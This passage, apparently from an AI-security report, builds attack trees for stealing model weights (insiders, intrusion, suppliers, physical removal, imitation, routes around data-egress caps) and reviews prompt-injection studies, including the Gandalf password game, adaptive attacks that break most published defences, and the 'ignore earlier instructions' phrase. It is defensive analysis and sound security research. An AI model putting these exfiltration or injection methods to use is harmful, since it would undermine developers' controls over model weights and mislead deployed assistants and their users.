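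Suppliers are a weak point too. In the October 2026 newsletter *AI #192*, thezvi reports that red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) got into Anthropic's Slack workspace through flaws in third-party products. Slack carries staff conversations, so the break-in was at most a first step towards the weights.

### From the list to a tree

Putting all 38 routes under one OR node would make the company look far weaker than it is. RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker advance towards the weights, even if the attacker needs other attacks to reach them. Many of the routes are therefore attack steps, not complete attack paths. A stolen password, for example, may give access to one system but not to the one that stores the weights, yet under a single OR node it would count as a completed theft.

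Grouping the routes by how the attacker gets in gives five branches:

| Branch | RAND's routes in it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | bribery, extortion, planted job candidates and similar | 5 |
| Remote intrusion | software flaws, stolen credentials, weak or bypassed access controls, intercepted signals | 20 |
| Suppliers | compromised services, code, vendors or machine-learning tools | 4 |
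| Physical access | from portable devices left on the premises to an armed break-in | 7 |
| Imitation | reconstructing or copying the model from its outputs | 2 |

Some of the sorting is a judgement call. Wiretaps, for example, fit "remote intrusion" only loosely.

The attribute for this tree is required skill, on a scale from 1 to 5. As before, an AND node takes the largest value among its children and an OR node the smallest.

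For theft of model weights, the skill an attack requires is a better measure than its cost. RAND warns that cost estimates mislead when the attacker is a state, because a state develops its tools once and uses them many times. A software flaw might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but an agency that already has it pays little to use it again. The bank-theft tree counted the full price of every step, which would make such an agency look much more constrained than it is.

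Here is the tree with invented values:

- An outsider gets the model or a close imitation (OR)
  - Insider (AND)
    - recruit or place someone who can copy the weights, 2
    - *n*: send the copy out over the network, 2
  - Remote intrusion (AND)
    - break into the company's systems, 3
    - reach the weights, 4
    - *n*, 2
  - Supplier (AND)
    - compromise a supplier, 3
    - reach the weights through its product, 3
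    - *n*, 2
  - Physical removal (AND)
    - get into the data centre, 4
    - take away a device that holds the weights, 3
  - Imitation (AND)
    - collect the model's outputs in bulk, 2
    - train another model on them, 3

The insider branch scores 2, although RAND puts disgruntled employees in OC3, because an employee who can already read the weights needs little skill to copy them. RAND grouped these employees with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment. The attribute does not measure access, which matters more than skill in this branch.

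The step *n* appears in three branches, but repeated steps don't distort a skill score.

### The easiest branch sets the level

The branches score 2, 4, 3, 4 and 3, so the root scores 2. In symbols, with $b$ for a branch and $s$ for a step in it,

$$\text{level} = \min_b\ \max_{s\in b}\ \text{skill}(s)$$

The company now has money for improvements. Each row of the table starts from the same undefended tree.

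| Improvement | Insider | Remote | Supplier | Physical | Imitation | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Harden the systems around the weights | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Restrict what employees can copy | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Restrict employees and vet suppliers | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Restrict employees, vet suppliers, block bulk collection of outputs | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

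Hardening the systems against remote intruders makes the second-strongest kind of attacker give up on that branch, but the root stays at 2 because the attacker bribes an employee instead. RAND likewise concludes that additional investment against one category of attack "does not compensate for gaps in securing against another".

Vetting suppliers also looks worthless when it comes second, because imitation still scores 3. Like the login key in the email tree, it helps only after the company has dealt with the other open branch.

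Under the formula, the company reaches a target level, such as level 4, only if every branch has at least one step at that level or higher. Once a branch has such a step, raising another step on it does not help the company reach the target.

Taken literally, that last sentence is bad security advice. RAND requires two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each meant to hold even if all the others fail. This is because a capable attacker sometimes knows of a flaw that nobody else does and can use it to defeat a layer immediately. If each layer fails against a given attacker one time in ten, and the failures are independent, two layers both fail one time in 100, and four all fail one time in 10,000. The skill calculation, like the hospital's hardest-step rule, gives one, two or four layers the same score, so it doesn't help decide how many obstacles to put on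 a branch.

It is also unclear whether imitation belongs in the tree. RAND's scope includes "theft, copying, or mimicry", so it keeps both imitation routes. But an imitator has to pay for training and may get a worse model than the original. Skill doesn't measure this difference in what the attacker gets. If the company removes the imitation branch, restricting employees and vetting suppliers is enough to reach 4. If it keeps the branch and sells public access to the model, it may never get above 3, and the tree will then show no benefit from protecting the actual weights. The company could avoid this by using separate trees for the weights and the capabilities, or by attaching damage values to nodes, as Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga do.

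### A cap at the step that most routes share

Three of the five branches contain *n*, sending the copy out over the network, so a countermeasure against *n* works on all three, and the company pays for it only once.

Model weights are unusually well suited to protection by a cap on the rate of outgoing data, because they are large. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, which take 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to copy at 1 gigabit a second. A cap of 10 megabits a second lengthens that to about 9.3 days. In 2025, Anthropic described its own caps as preliminary and singled them out as the control most specific to protecting weights.

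RAND's proposed caps are far tighter than 10 megabits a second. At SL3, one of the permitted ways for researchers to work with the weights limits total output to less than 1% of the weights' size per year. At SL4, a hardware limit covers every connection, and RAND suggests setting it at 5% a year. For a terabyte of weights, 5% a year is about 12.7 kilobits a second, nearly 800 times slower than the 10-megabit line.

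However, a thief often needs less data than the full model takes up. Models often still work well with 4 bits per weight instead of 16, which cuts a terabyte to 250 gigabytes. Part of a model may also be dangerous on its own. RAND recommends assuming that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its size in memory.

| Outgoing limit | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
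| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 5% of a terabyte a year | 20 years | 2 years |

How much the delay is worth depends on whether anyone notices. Suppose the security team discovers a copy in progress after three days on average, with the same chance of discovery at every moment. (The three days are invented.) The probability that the thief finishes undetected is then

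$$P = e^{-T/3}$$

where $T$ is the copying time in days. At 10 megabits a second, a thief who needs the full terabyte succeeds 5% of the time. One who needs 250 gigabytes succeeds 46% of the time, and one who needs 100 gigabytes 73% of the time. Without the cap, at 1 gigabit a second, even the full terabyte gets out 97% of the time. So a loose cap is a bet on the thief needing the whole file and on the detection team being awake.

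The tight cap does not depend on detecting the theft. Thiergart and colleagues want the limit in hardware so that it holds even when an attempt goes undetected and the other controls have failed. The two years that theft would take under this cap would also give the model time to lose much of its value.

A cap is also the only item in the tree that can slow attacks by routes the tree doesn't list. RAND tells defenders to assume that some attack routes are still unknown to security experts. An attacker who gets in by an unlisted route still has to move the data out, and faces the same delay as any other attacker if they use the capped network. The company gets this protection without estimating how many routes it has missed.

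### Routes around the cap

The cap on network transfers doesn't stop a thief who carries out a storage device. It can even make this branch more attractive to attackers, because it moves legitimate transfers onto physical media too. Under the SL5 draft, the isolated zones that hold weights may not connect to each other over a network, and any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Those drives need guards and careful control of the encryption keys, and the tree needs a step for stealing the drives in transit.

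Imitation also avoids the cap, because the imitator collects outputs that the company means to release. At about four bytes per token, an allowance of 50 gigabytes a year allows roughly 12 billion tokens of text, which is a lot of training material. Blocking imitation takes other measures, such as the SL3 requirement to look for suspicious volumes of queries across a user's sessions and across all users together.

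A third way around the cap is to steal a forgotten copy from a server outside the capped zone. RAND uses stray copies to illustrate how a single gap can defeat an otherwise comprehensive defence. The cap therefore requires centralising the weights in a few controlled places, and neither measure is worth much without the other. Bob, in Kordy and Wideł's example, likewise needed both encryption and security training.

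The cap also protects only large files. RAND concedes that the approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. It does nothing for research ideas, which someone can pass on in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers those separately, with 44 attack routes and five levels of its own.

### What the cap costs researchers

RAND's experts disagreed strongly about output limits. Some called them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and impossible to impose without severely harming legitimate use.

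Both camps could be right about different kinds of work. At 12.7 kilobits a second, a protected system can send out about 400 tokens of plain text a second, enough to serve eight customers at once at 50 tokens a second each. Compression would help a little, but a public product with millions of users cannot run on one such allowance. The developer could put each server in its own capped setup, which RAND permits, but 100 setups could together release 5 terabytes a year.

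The limit is easier to accept for internal research. Thiergart and colleagues have this use in mind because they expect the most valuable models to do research inside the company. They suggest moving systems that use a lot of data inside the protected zone and sending out only results, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. Their approach assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. They say the company needs a different control where that is false.

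Individual researchers would still notice the restrictions. In one of RAND's SL3 arrangements, they can run any code they like on the weights, but each is limited to about a gigabyte of output a month. Many existing tools for debugging models and studying their internals break the SL3 rules because they give the user full access to the weights.

The company should also cap the total released by all accounts, not just each person's share. RAND suggests up to 50 accounts with a quota, and the same passage gives 1% of the model a year as an example of a total limit. At a gigabyte a month each, 50 accounts could release 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model. One dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to remove 100 gigabytes, but an attacker in control of all 50 accounts could do it in two months.

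The rules may most disrupt training spread over several sites, which requires exchanging large amounts of data between data centres. The SL5 draft says its rules could make such training infeasible. Its one suggestion, labelled speculative, is to synchronise the sites once a day by carrying drives between them. A developer whose next model depends on linking several data centres would consider this restriction a much greater burden than the cost of the hardware.

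### Buying a level or choosing item by item

A company using RAND's work can choose which attackers it wants to stop and buy every measure in the matching security level. Alternatively, it can price each measure separately and search for the best portfolio, as the meter study did with integer programs.

One argument for buying a level is that, by the formula above, every branch has to reach the target, and a level's list of measures brings them all to the same standard. This approach also requires no invented probabilities. The company has to decide which attackers it fears, which is hard enough, but it can rely on the experts' judgement to choose the measures. At SL1 and SL2, where those experts largely agreed, an optimiser seems unlikely to add much. In its later report on research ideas, RAND thinks most leading developers may already have many of the measures at the lower levels.

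Outsiders can also check whether an organisation meets a security level. RAND objects to flexible frameworks because organisations that define their own needs reach wildly different ideas of adequate security, which is a problem when the public bears part of the loss. Another RAND study, of how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards, lists clear requirements and verification among the foundations of a working regime. An inspector can verify that two people must approve access to the weights, but would struggle to verify an estimate that a bribe has a 3% chance of success.

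There are also good reasons to choose measures individually instead of adopting a whole security level. RAND found more agreement about which measures belong in a level than about which of them contribute most to security, and a company that adopts the whole level never finds out. SL3 includes decoy systems that alert the security team when someone touches them, though RAND notes that many experts consider these ineffective. SL3 also combines measures against insiders with measures against outside criminals, so a company with an unusual mix of threats may pay for protection it hardly needs. RAND says the levels should inform a security team's decisions, not replace them.

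A small example shows what each approach catches. Take the weight-theft tree and a target of 4. The company can buy four items, with invented prices in millions of dollars:

- insider controls, 6, which raise the insider branch to 4
- supplier controls, 5, which raise the supplier branch to 4
- imitation controls, 4, which raise the imitation branch to 4
- a tight cap on outgoing data, 8, which raises *n* to 5

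The last column of the table gives the root's level after the worst single failure among the items bought.

| Portfolio | Price | Root if everything works | Root after the worst single failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap and imitation controls | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Insider, supplier and imitation controls | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| Cap, insider and imitation controls | 18 | 4 | 3 |
| All four | 23 | 4 | 3 |

An optimiser that treats the tree as accurate selects the first portfolio, which reaches the target at a cost of 12. The insider controls seem unnecessary because the cap already stops an employee from sending the weights out. If someone then finds an old copy of the weights on a server outside the cap, the value of the insider branch falls back to 2, and the root's value falls with it.

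With the full bundle, the root stays at level 4 even after that discovery. But if the company only needs to stay at level 3 or better after any one failure, it can do so for 18 and save the 5 it would have spent on suppliers. Spending the extra 5 keeps the root at 4 instead of 3 if the cap fails. A company that depends heavily on outside software might well pay for that.

The optimiser used the wrong objective. It found the cheapest portfolio that works when no countermeasure fails, and redundancy always looks like waste under that objective. Finding the cheapest portfolio that still works after a failure doesn't require probabilities either, only a second calculation for each item. The better way to combine the two approaches seems to be to start from the prescribed level and test what happens when each item is missing, since this keeps the breadth of the list and still identifies items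 that add nothing. However, the test doesn't measure protection against unlisted paths, so an item that appears to add nothing is worth reviewing before the company drops it.

With either method, it is harder to decide what order to buy the measures in. RAND generally advises companies to complete one security level before investing in the next, because the costs rise steeply. It makes an exception for measures that take so long that companies can't wait to start them, and Thiergart and colleagues base their whole draft on that exception. Chip makers need years to add security features, and refitting a finished data centre is slow. A developer that may want SL5 in 2029 therefore has to make some of its most expensive purchases now, even though the cheapest attack may still be theft by a disgruntled employee.

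## A public prompt-injection game: measuring what defences stop and what they cost users

Nagaraja and Bahsi relied only on their own judgement when they lowered the hospital's score to account for its guardrails. To measure a defence's effect, a developer has to let people attack it and check how it affects people who aren't attacking. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) did both in *Gandalf the Red*, using a public web game in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. Lakera, the security company behind the game, released about 279,000 of the players' prompts.

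### The game

The data come from a trial in October and November 2024 with about 15,400 players. Pfister and colleagues randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4) and one of three tasks. In the general task, the model is an open-ended chatbot. In the topic task, it should talk only about wizards. In the summarisation task, it summarises whatever text the player submits. This task imitates indirect prompt injection, because the player has to hide instructions in material the model should treat as data.

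Each player then meets up to six levels of defence:

- **A:** none. The model knows the password and has no instruction to protect it.
- **B:** a short instruction, which in the general task tells the model not to reveal the password.
- **C1, substring check:** B plus a filter that blocks messages containing certain words, such as "password", and answers containing the password itself.
- **C2, model checker:** B plus a second call to the same model, which judges whether the player has extracted the password.
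- **C3, strong prompt:** a much longer instruction, with examples of what to refuse and what to answer.
- **D:** a combination of the C defences.

Players meet the three C levels in random order, so those levels can be compared for a given task and model. Level D cannot be compared with them because only players who have beaten all three reach it.

### Attackers and users as separate populations

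Pfister and colleagues analyse the game with a model they call D-SEC, the Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model. It treats attackers and legitimate users as two separate populations. Both interact with the application in sessions of one or more steps, each consisting of a prompt and a response. An attacker can use each response to improve the next attempt. The developer of an application $\mathcal{M}$ chooses the defence $\mathcal{D}$ that maximises

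$$V^{\lambda}_{\mathcal{M}}(\mathcal{D}) = (1-\lambda)\,Q_{\mathcal{M}}(\mathcal{D}) + \lambda\,R_{\mathcal{M}}(\mathcal{D})$$

Here $V$ is the value to the developer, $Q$ is security, $R$ is usefulness to legitimate users, and $\lambda$ is a weight that runs from 0, for a developer who cares only about security, to 1, for one who cares only about usefulness.

To measure $Q$ and $R$, let $B = 1$ if the defence blocked a session and $B = 0$ if it didn't. For an attacker (superscript $A$), "blocked" means that every attempt failed. For a user (superscript $U$), it means that the defence blocked at least one legitimate prompt. Then

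$$Q = \mathbb{P}(B^{A}=1), \qquad R = \mathbb{P}(B^{U}=0)$$

The first is the attacker failure rate and the second the session completion rate.

The attacker failure rate is measured per person, not per prompt, so it depends on how many attempts each person makes. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of working, an attacker has a 33% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and an 87% chance in 100.

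### A front of attacker success against user harm

Everyone who plays the game is an attacker, so Pfister and colleagues needed legitimate prompts from elsewhere. They took 1,000 ordinary prompts from a public chatbot dataset and wrote 60 harmless ones that look suspicious, such as a request for good ways to protect a password. They ran both sets through the general task and left out any prompt that the undefended model refused.

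| Model and defence | Attackers stopped | Ordinary prompts blocked | Borderline prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, substring check | 66% | 2.4% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, model checker | 56% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, strong prompt | 88% | 0.1% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4, substring check | 43% | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4, model checker | 39% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4, strong prompt | 93% | 0.2% | 3.5% |

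Each pair below gives the percentage of borderline prompts a defence blocks, then the percentage of attackers who succeed against it. Lower is better for both. On GPT-4o-mini, the model checker scores (1.7, 44), the strong prompt (11.9, 12) and the substring check (23.7, 34). The strong prompt beats the substring check on both measures, so only the strong prompt and the model checker are on the Pareto front. If we measure blocking on ordinary prompts instead, the strong prompt dominates both alternatives and is the only defence on the front. On GPT-4, it dominates both with either set of prompts.

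The two-point front is uncertain because 1.7% and 11.9% are only one and seven prompts out of 59. The strong prompt's security may also be overstated, because for the first three weeks of the trial a bug put a second, incorrect password into the strong prompt for the general task. A player could therefore extract a password and still fail. Pfister and colleagues believe this made little difference, but they didn't check.

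### Harm without a refusal

A defence can also make answers worse without blocking anything. Pfister and colleagues compared the undefended model's answers with its answers to the same prompts under the two defensive instructions. With the strong prompt, GPT-4's answers had a median length of about 85% of the undefended ones, compared with 98% for the short instruction. The strong prompt's answers also differed more in content from the undefended ones.

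The strong prompt blocked 0.2% of ordinary prompts on GPT-4, but this figure probably understates its harm because the prompt also shortened answers it didn't block. A separate filter doesn't have this problem, because it either blocks an answer or leaves it unchanged. Shorter answers aren't always worse, though, and nobody asked users which they preferred.

### Why user harm belongs in the budget

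A defender choosing a portfolio of countermeasures needs a limit on harm to users as well as a limit on spending, or a way to put a monetary value on that harm. Otherwise, the best choice would be to block every message, which costs almost nothing and stops every attack.

Suppose that a share $\pi$ of all sessions are attacks, that a successful attack costs the developer $L$, and that blocking a legitimate session costs $k$. The expected loss per session is

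$$\pi L\,(1-Q) + (1-\pi)\,k\,(1-R)$$

Minimising this loss is the same as maximising $V$ with

$$\lambda = \frac{(1-\pi)k}{\pi L + (1-\pi)k}$$

A developer who uses GPT-4o-mini might see one attack in 1,000 sessions and lose $5 for each blocked user (invented figures). The two defences are equally good when $\lambda$ is about 0.76, so the strong prompt is better if a successful attack costs $10,000 ($\lambda$ about 0.33) and the model checker is better if it costs $1,000 ($\lambda$ about 0.83). This assumes that every user sends borderline prompts. If only one user in 20 does, the strong prompt is better in both cases.

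Equal weights still imply a judgement about how bad a successful attack is compared with a blocked user. With one attack in 1,000 sessions, $\lambda = 0.5$ treats the attack as 999 times as bad. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses equal weights when it ranks defences by adding the percentage of tasks completed under attack to the percentage of attacks that fail. In its simulated banking tests, the new defence scores 130.55 and an existing one, Meta-SecAlign, scores 123.61, although Meta-SecAlign lets through fewer attacks (1.39% instead of 5.56%). Meta-SecAlign would rank first for any $\lambda$ below about 0.27.

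User harm also differs from money in that it doesn't add up across a portfolio. On GPT-4, the three C defences block 26.3%, 3.5% and 3.5% of borderline prompts, a total of 33.3%. Level D, which combines them, blocks 26.3%, the same as the substring check alone. Adding the separate figures would overstate the portfolio's harm, much as counting a shared countermeasure once per branch overstates its cost, so the defences have to be tested together.

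### Layers, and the rule that combines them

Pfister and colleagues tested whether the defences stop different attacks. They took the last prompt from each session at the C levels in the general and topic tasks, dropped those that level B could already stop, and sent the rest to all three C defences. Only 14.5% of these attacks failed against all three, so the defences overlap much less than three similar filters would.

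The benefit of layering defences depends on the rule for combining them. Blocking a prompt when any of the three defences flags it stops 87% of the attacks but lets through only 62% of the borderline prompts. Blocking only when all three flag it stops 15% of the attacks and lets through 99% of the borderline prompts.

There are many rules between blocking when any defence triggers and blocking only when all three do. Three defences can trigger in eight combinations, and the developer can block or allow each one, which gives $2^8 = 256$ rules. Pfister and colleagues tried them all. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the best rule scores 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the "any" rule and 0.57 for the "all" rule. At $\lambda = 0.75$ the scores are 0.85, 0.68 and 0.78, and the best rule allows cases where only the substring check triggers. Choosing and scoring a rule on the same 60 user prompts probably inflates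 its score slightly. Even so, a tree that lists three countermeasures and their prices omits the choice of rule, which costs nothing and changes the result considerably.

The 87% is also optimistic, because players wrote each of these prompts against one defence, not the combination. Attackers who optimise against a known defence, as in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), would do better.

### Restricting the task

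Narrowing what the application did made the password harder to extract. Players attacking GPT-4 beat an average of 1.73 levels in the general task, 1.37 in the topic task and 1.28 in the summarisation task. The effect was clearest at level B, which has the weakest defence, where GPT-4o-mini stopped 38% of attackers in the general task, 73% in the topic task and 81% in the summarisation task.

Pfister and colleagues ran their user prompts only through the general task, so they measured how well the restriction stops attacks but not how much it limits legitimate users. That effect depends almost entirely on the product. A shop's customer-service assistant can refuse to write poems with little effect on its customers, but a general assistant that could discuss only wizards would lose most of its users.

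### Defences that respond to earlier attempts

Most attackers try several prompts before one works, so a defence can use the failed attempts to identify them. The adaptive defence in Pfister and colleagues' study counts how often a session triggers the ordinary defence and closes the session when the count reaches a threshold $T$. They tested it on sessions whose winning prompt got past all three C defences. With the combined defence and $T = 3$, it stopped 75% of these sessions, because earlier attempts had already triggered the combined defence three times.

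Legitimate users trigger the defence too. If it wrongly flags each prompt with probability $p$, independently of the others, a user with $L$ prompts to send finishes the session with probability

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\binom{L}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{L-k}$$

On GPT-4o-mini, the combined defence flags 2.2% of ordinary prompts and 32.2% of borderline ones. With $L = 10$ and $T = 3$, 99.9% of ordinary users finish, but only 33% of borderline users do. Pfister and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold $T$ that maximises $V$, which is 2 for borderline users when $\lambda = 0.4$.

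The independence assumption hides who bears the harm. Someone who needs help with a password will mention passwords in most of their messages, so the defence repeatedly flags the same person while others never notice it. An attacker may also be able to defeat the countermeasure by opening a new session from another account. In a tree, this would be an attack step, like wearing down the approver in the email tree, and it might take very little effort.

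### From attack data to a tree's attributes

Attack data like this can replace some of the invented values in the earlier trees. Lakera's *gandalf rct subsampled*, one of the released datasets, includes the time of each prompt, an anonymous user code, the level, which defence blocked the prompt and how many seconds the defender took. An analyst could use these fields and the player results to estimate an attack step's probability of success, the time it takes and its chance of triggering a defence. The defender's time also indicates part of the defence's running cost.

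In an example tree, the password can leak either through a chatbot built on GPT-4o-mini or through a stolen staff account. The stolen-account branch has an invented success probability of 20%, and the root's probability is again the larger of the two branches'.

| Chatbot defence | Success through the chatbot | Success at the root | Borderline prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checker | 44% | 44% | 1.7% |
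| Strong prompt | 12% | 20% | 11.9% |
| All three combined | 0% | 20% | 32.2% |

At the root of the attack-defence tree, the combined defence gives the same protection as the strong prompt but blocks nearly three times as many borderline prompts. It looks best to someone who studies only the chatbot.

The number of attempts needed for a success could measure an attacker's effort, but it is easy to underestimate. Pfister and colleagues report an average of 35.4 attempts against the strong prompt on GPT-4o-mini, counting only players who succeeded. If two of ten players succeed after 5 and 15 attempts and the other eight give up after 20, the successful players average 10 attempts. But the whole group makes 180 attempts for two successes, or 90 per success, which is a better estimate of how many attempts a persistent attacker needs if every attempt has the same chance of working.

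The success rate for level D depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Pfister and colleagues report that only 2.9% of the players who tried level D in the general task beat it, but their session success rates are 19% on GPT-3.5, 0% on GPT-4o-mini and 22% on GPT-4. The 2.9% matches the share of all players who beat level D (0.7%) divided by the share who beat every C level (24.4%), and some of that second group may never have tried level D. Using 2.9% in a tree would make the combined defence look far stronger than the session results do.

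The session results are also biased. On GPT-4, level D stops 78% of attackers and the strong prompt alone stops 93%, even though level D contains the strong prompt. The extra layers are unlikely to have helped attackers, so the difference comes from level D having better players.

Estimates also don't transfer well between applications. After adjusting for level and model, Pfister and colleagues found that telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions worked about half the time in the summarisation task and a fifth of the time in the general task.

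### What a game leaves out

A player who quits out of boredom counts as an attacker whom the defence stopped. A criminal who expects to be paid would probably continue, so the game probably overstates how often the defences would stop serious attackers. The task is also limited to extracting one secret word, which gives a clear test of success but doesn't involve sending emails or moving money. The models all date from 2024 or earlier.

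Lakera also has a commercial interest in the results. Its *Evaluation Datasets* page helps customers test a product called Check Point AI Guardrails. Companies that sell separate filters benefit from evidence that defensive instructions inside a model harm users. However, the strong prompt did best in the published figures. Pfister and colleagues warn against ranking the types of defence because they put more work into the strong prompt than into the model checker. They also released their code so that others can check the analysis.

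### Security and usefulness on current agents

Larger contests have since moved from passwords to agents, which are models that can use tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports roughly 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. For prohibited actions, the average success rate was 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. These figures suit the email tree better than figures from a password game, because they separate attackers who type to the assistant from those who plant text for it to read. A later contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), also covers coding and computer use. It produced a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks. Most of them are unpublished, but developers can ask for an evaluation against them.

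The developer can't get the other half of $V$ from either set of attack results. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a defence can lower its attack success rate with crude refusals, and that benchmarks don't adequately measure the damage to legitimate work. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), two detectors, DeBERTa and PromptArmor, both let through 7.5% of attacks, but usefulness was 40% with DeBERTa and 90% with PromptArmor.

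A filter can also be a poor choice when the model already resists most attacks without it. In *AutoDojo* (2026), fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. Adding a filter called PIGuard reduced their success rate to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

The broadest comparison comes from *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), which added indirect injections to existing tests of agents' usefulness and had a language model revise each injection for up to 12 rounds. The table shows results for DeepSeek-v4-flash on AppWorld, which simulates a personal assistant, and Terminal-Bench, which sets command-line tasks. Spotlighting and sandwiching change the prompt, PromptArmor tries to detect injections, and CaMeL changes the system around the model. Usefulness is the agent's score with no attack.

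| Defence | AppWorld, attack success | AppWorld, usefulness | Terminal-Bench, attack success | Terminal-Bench, usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 82.5% | 44.4% | 82.2% |
| Spotlighting | 25.0% | 80.4% | 37.8% | 77.8% |
| Sandwiching | 20.8% | 73.6% | 22.2% | 68.9% |
| PromptArmor | 35.4% | 78.0% | 35.6% | 82.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

None of the eight defences that Wang and colleagues tested did well on both measures. The Pareto front also varies by benchmark, so developers have no single one to copy. Spotlighting dominates PromptArmor on AppWorld. The order reverses on Terminal-Bench, although the two defences differ there by only one successful attack out of 45.

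On Terminal-Bench, CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks, so it was no more useful than the defence that blocks everything. Its perfect security score is uncertain because Wang and colleagues had trouble delivering the injections to it. CaMeL also used about 2.3 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, so it would cost the developer more money to run.

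## Twelve published defences against adaptive attackers: how measured protection fell

An adaptive attacker knows which countermeasures are in place and designs the attack against them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues took twelve published defences, most of which had originally let through almost no attacks, and chose a method of attack to suit each one. Most of the twelve then let through more than 90%.

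| Kind of defence | Name | Success rate under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | above 95% for both |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% for both |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Filter models | PromptGuard | 94% |
| | Protect AI, Model Armor | 90% for both |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
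| | MELON | 95% |

The attack success rates reported earlier were much lower. Meta-SecAlign's was 2%, and the two defences in the first row let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks. RPO and Circuit Breakers guard against jailbreaks, and the other ten are mainly for prompt injection. The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the twelve defences. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacker plenty of computing power, to test whether a determined attacker could break each defence, not what resources that would take.

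### What a defence adds to the model behind it

The value of a countermeasure depends on how much it lowers the attacker's success rate, so an attack-defence tree should also include the success rate with no defence. The next table gives this rate for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on simulated office and travel tasks. The attacker had up to 800 attempts at each target.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median attempts to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
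|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

An analyst who had only the first column would draw MELON and PIGuard as closed inhibition gates, or give the attack step a probability of zero. Either choice would reflect a fixed attack written before the defender bought anything, rather than one adapted to the defences. Relying on such measurements would hardly have been safer than relying on the hospital's assumed guardrail effects.

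With no defence, the fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini failed every time, while the adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time. A defence that did nothing would therefore have scored perfectly against the fixed attack. Spotlighting was among the defences that did help, cutting the adaptive attack's success rate to 47%, but it had made almost no difference on Gemini, so a developer can't assume a defence will work as well on one model as it did on another.

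Keeping MELON's method secret helped a little. On a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, the attack got past MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know the method and 95% of the time when the attacker did. A defender loses that 19-point advantage once the attacker reads the paper.

### The human testers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant beat each challenge. People and the automated search attempted the same 29 scenarios, and people succeeded in all of them while the search succeeded in 69%.

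Much of that advantage came from having many people attack. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Even so, the group's combined result matters more than the average person's to a company whose assistant is open to the public, because many people can attack it.

The contest's success rates per submission shouldn't go into an attack-defence tree. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against the undefended model and 23.8% against the same model behind PromptGuard. A filter that only blocks text can hardly help an attacker, so the gap more likely reflects who took part and how often they submitted variants of a text that had worked.

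### Prompt injection against current models

Newer models resist prompt injection much better, but an attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. The figures below for Claude models, Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol come from Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with each model), as reported by VentureBeat and in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last three rows come from a public tracker run by the security company Gray Swan, as described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

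| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | operating a graphical interface | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | coding | 1 | 7.0%, or 2.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5 | indirect-injection benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | indirect-injection benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
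| Muse Spark | indirect-injection benchmark | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | indirect-injection benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |
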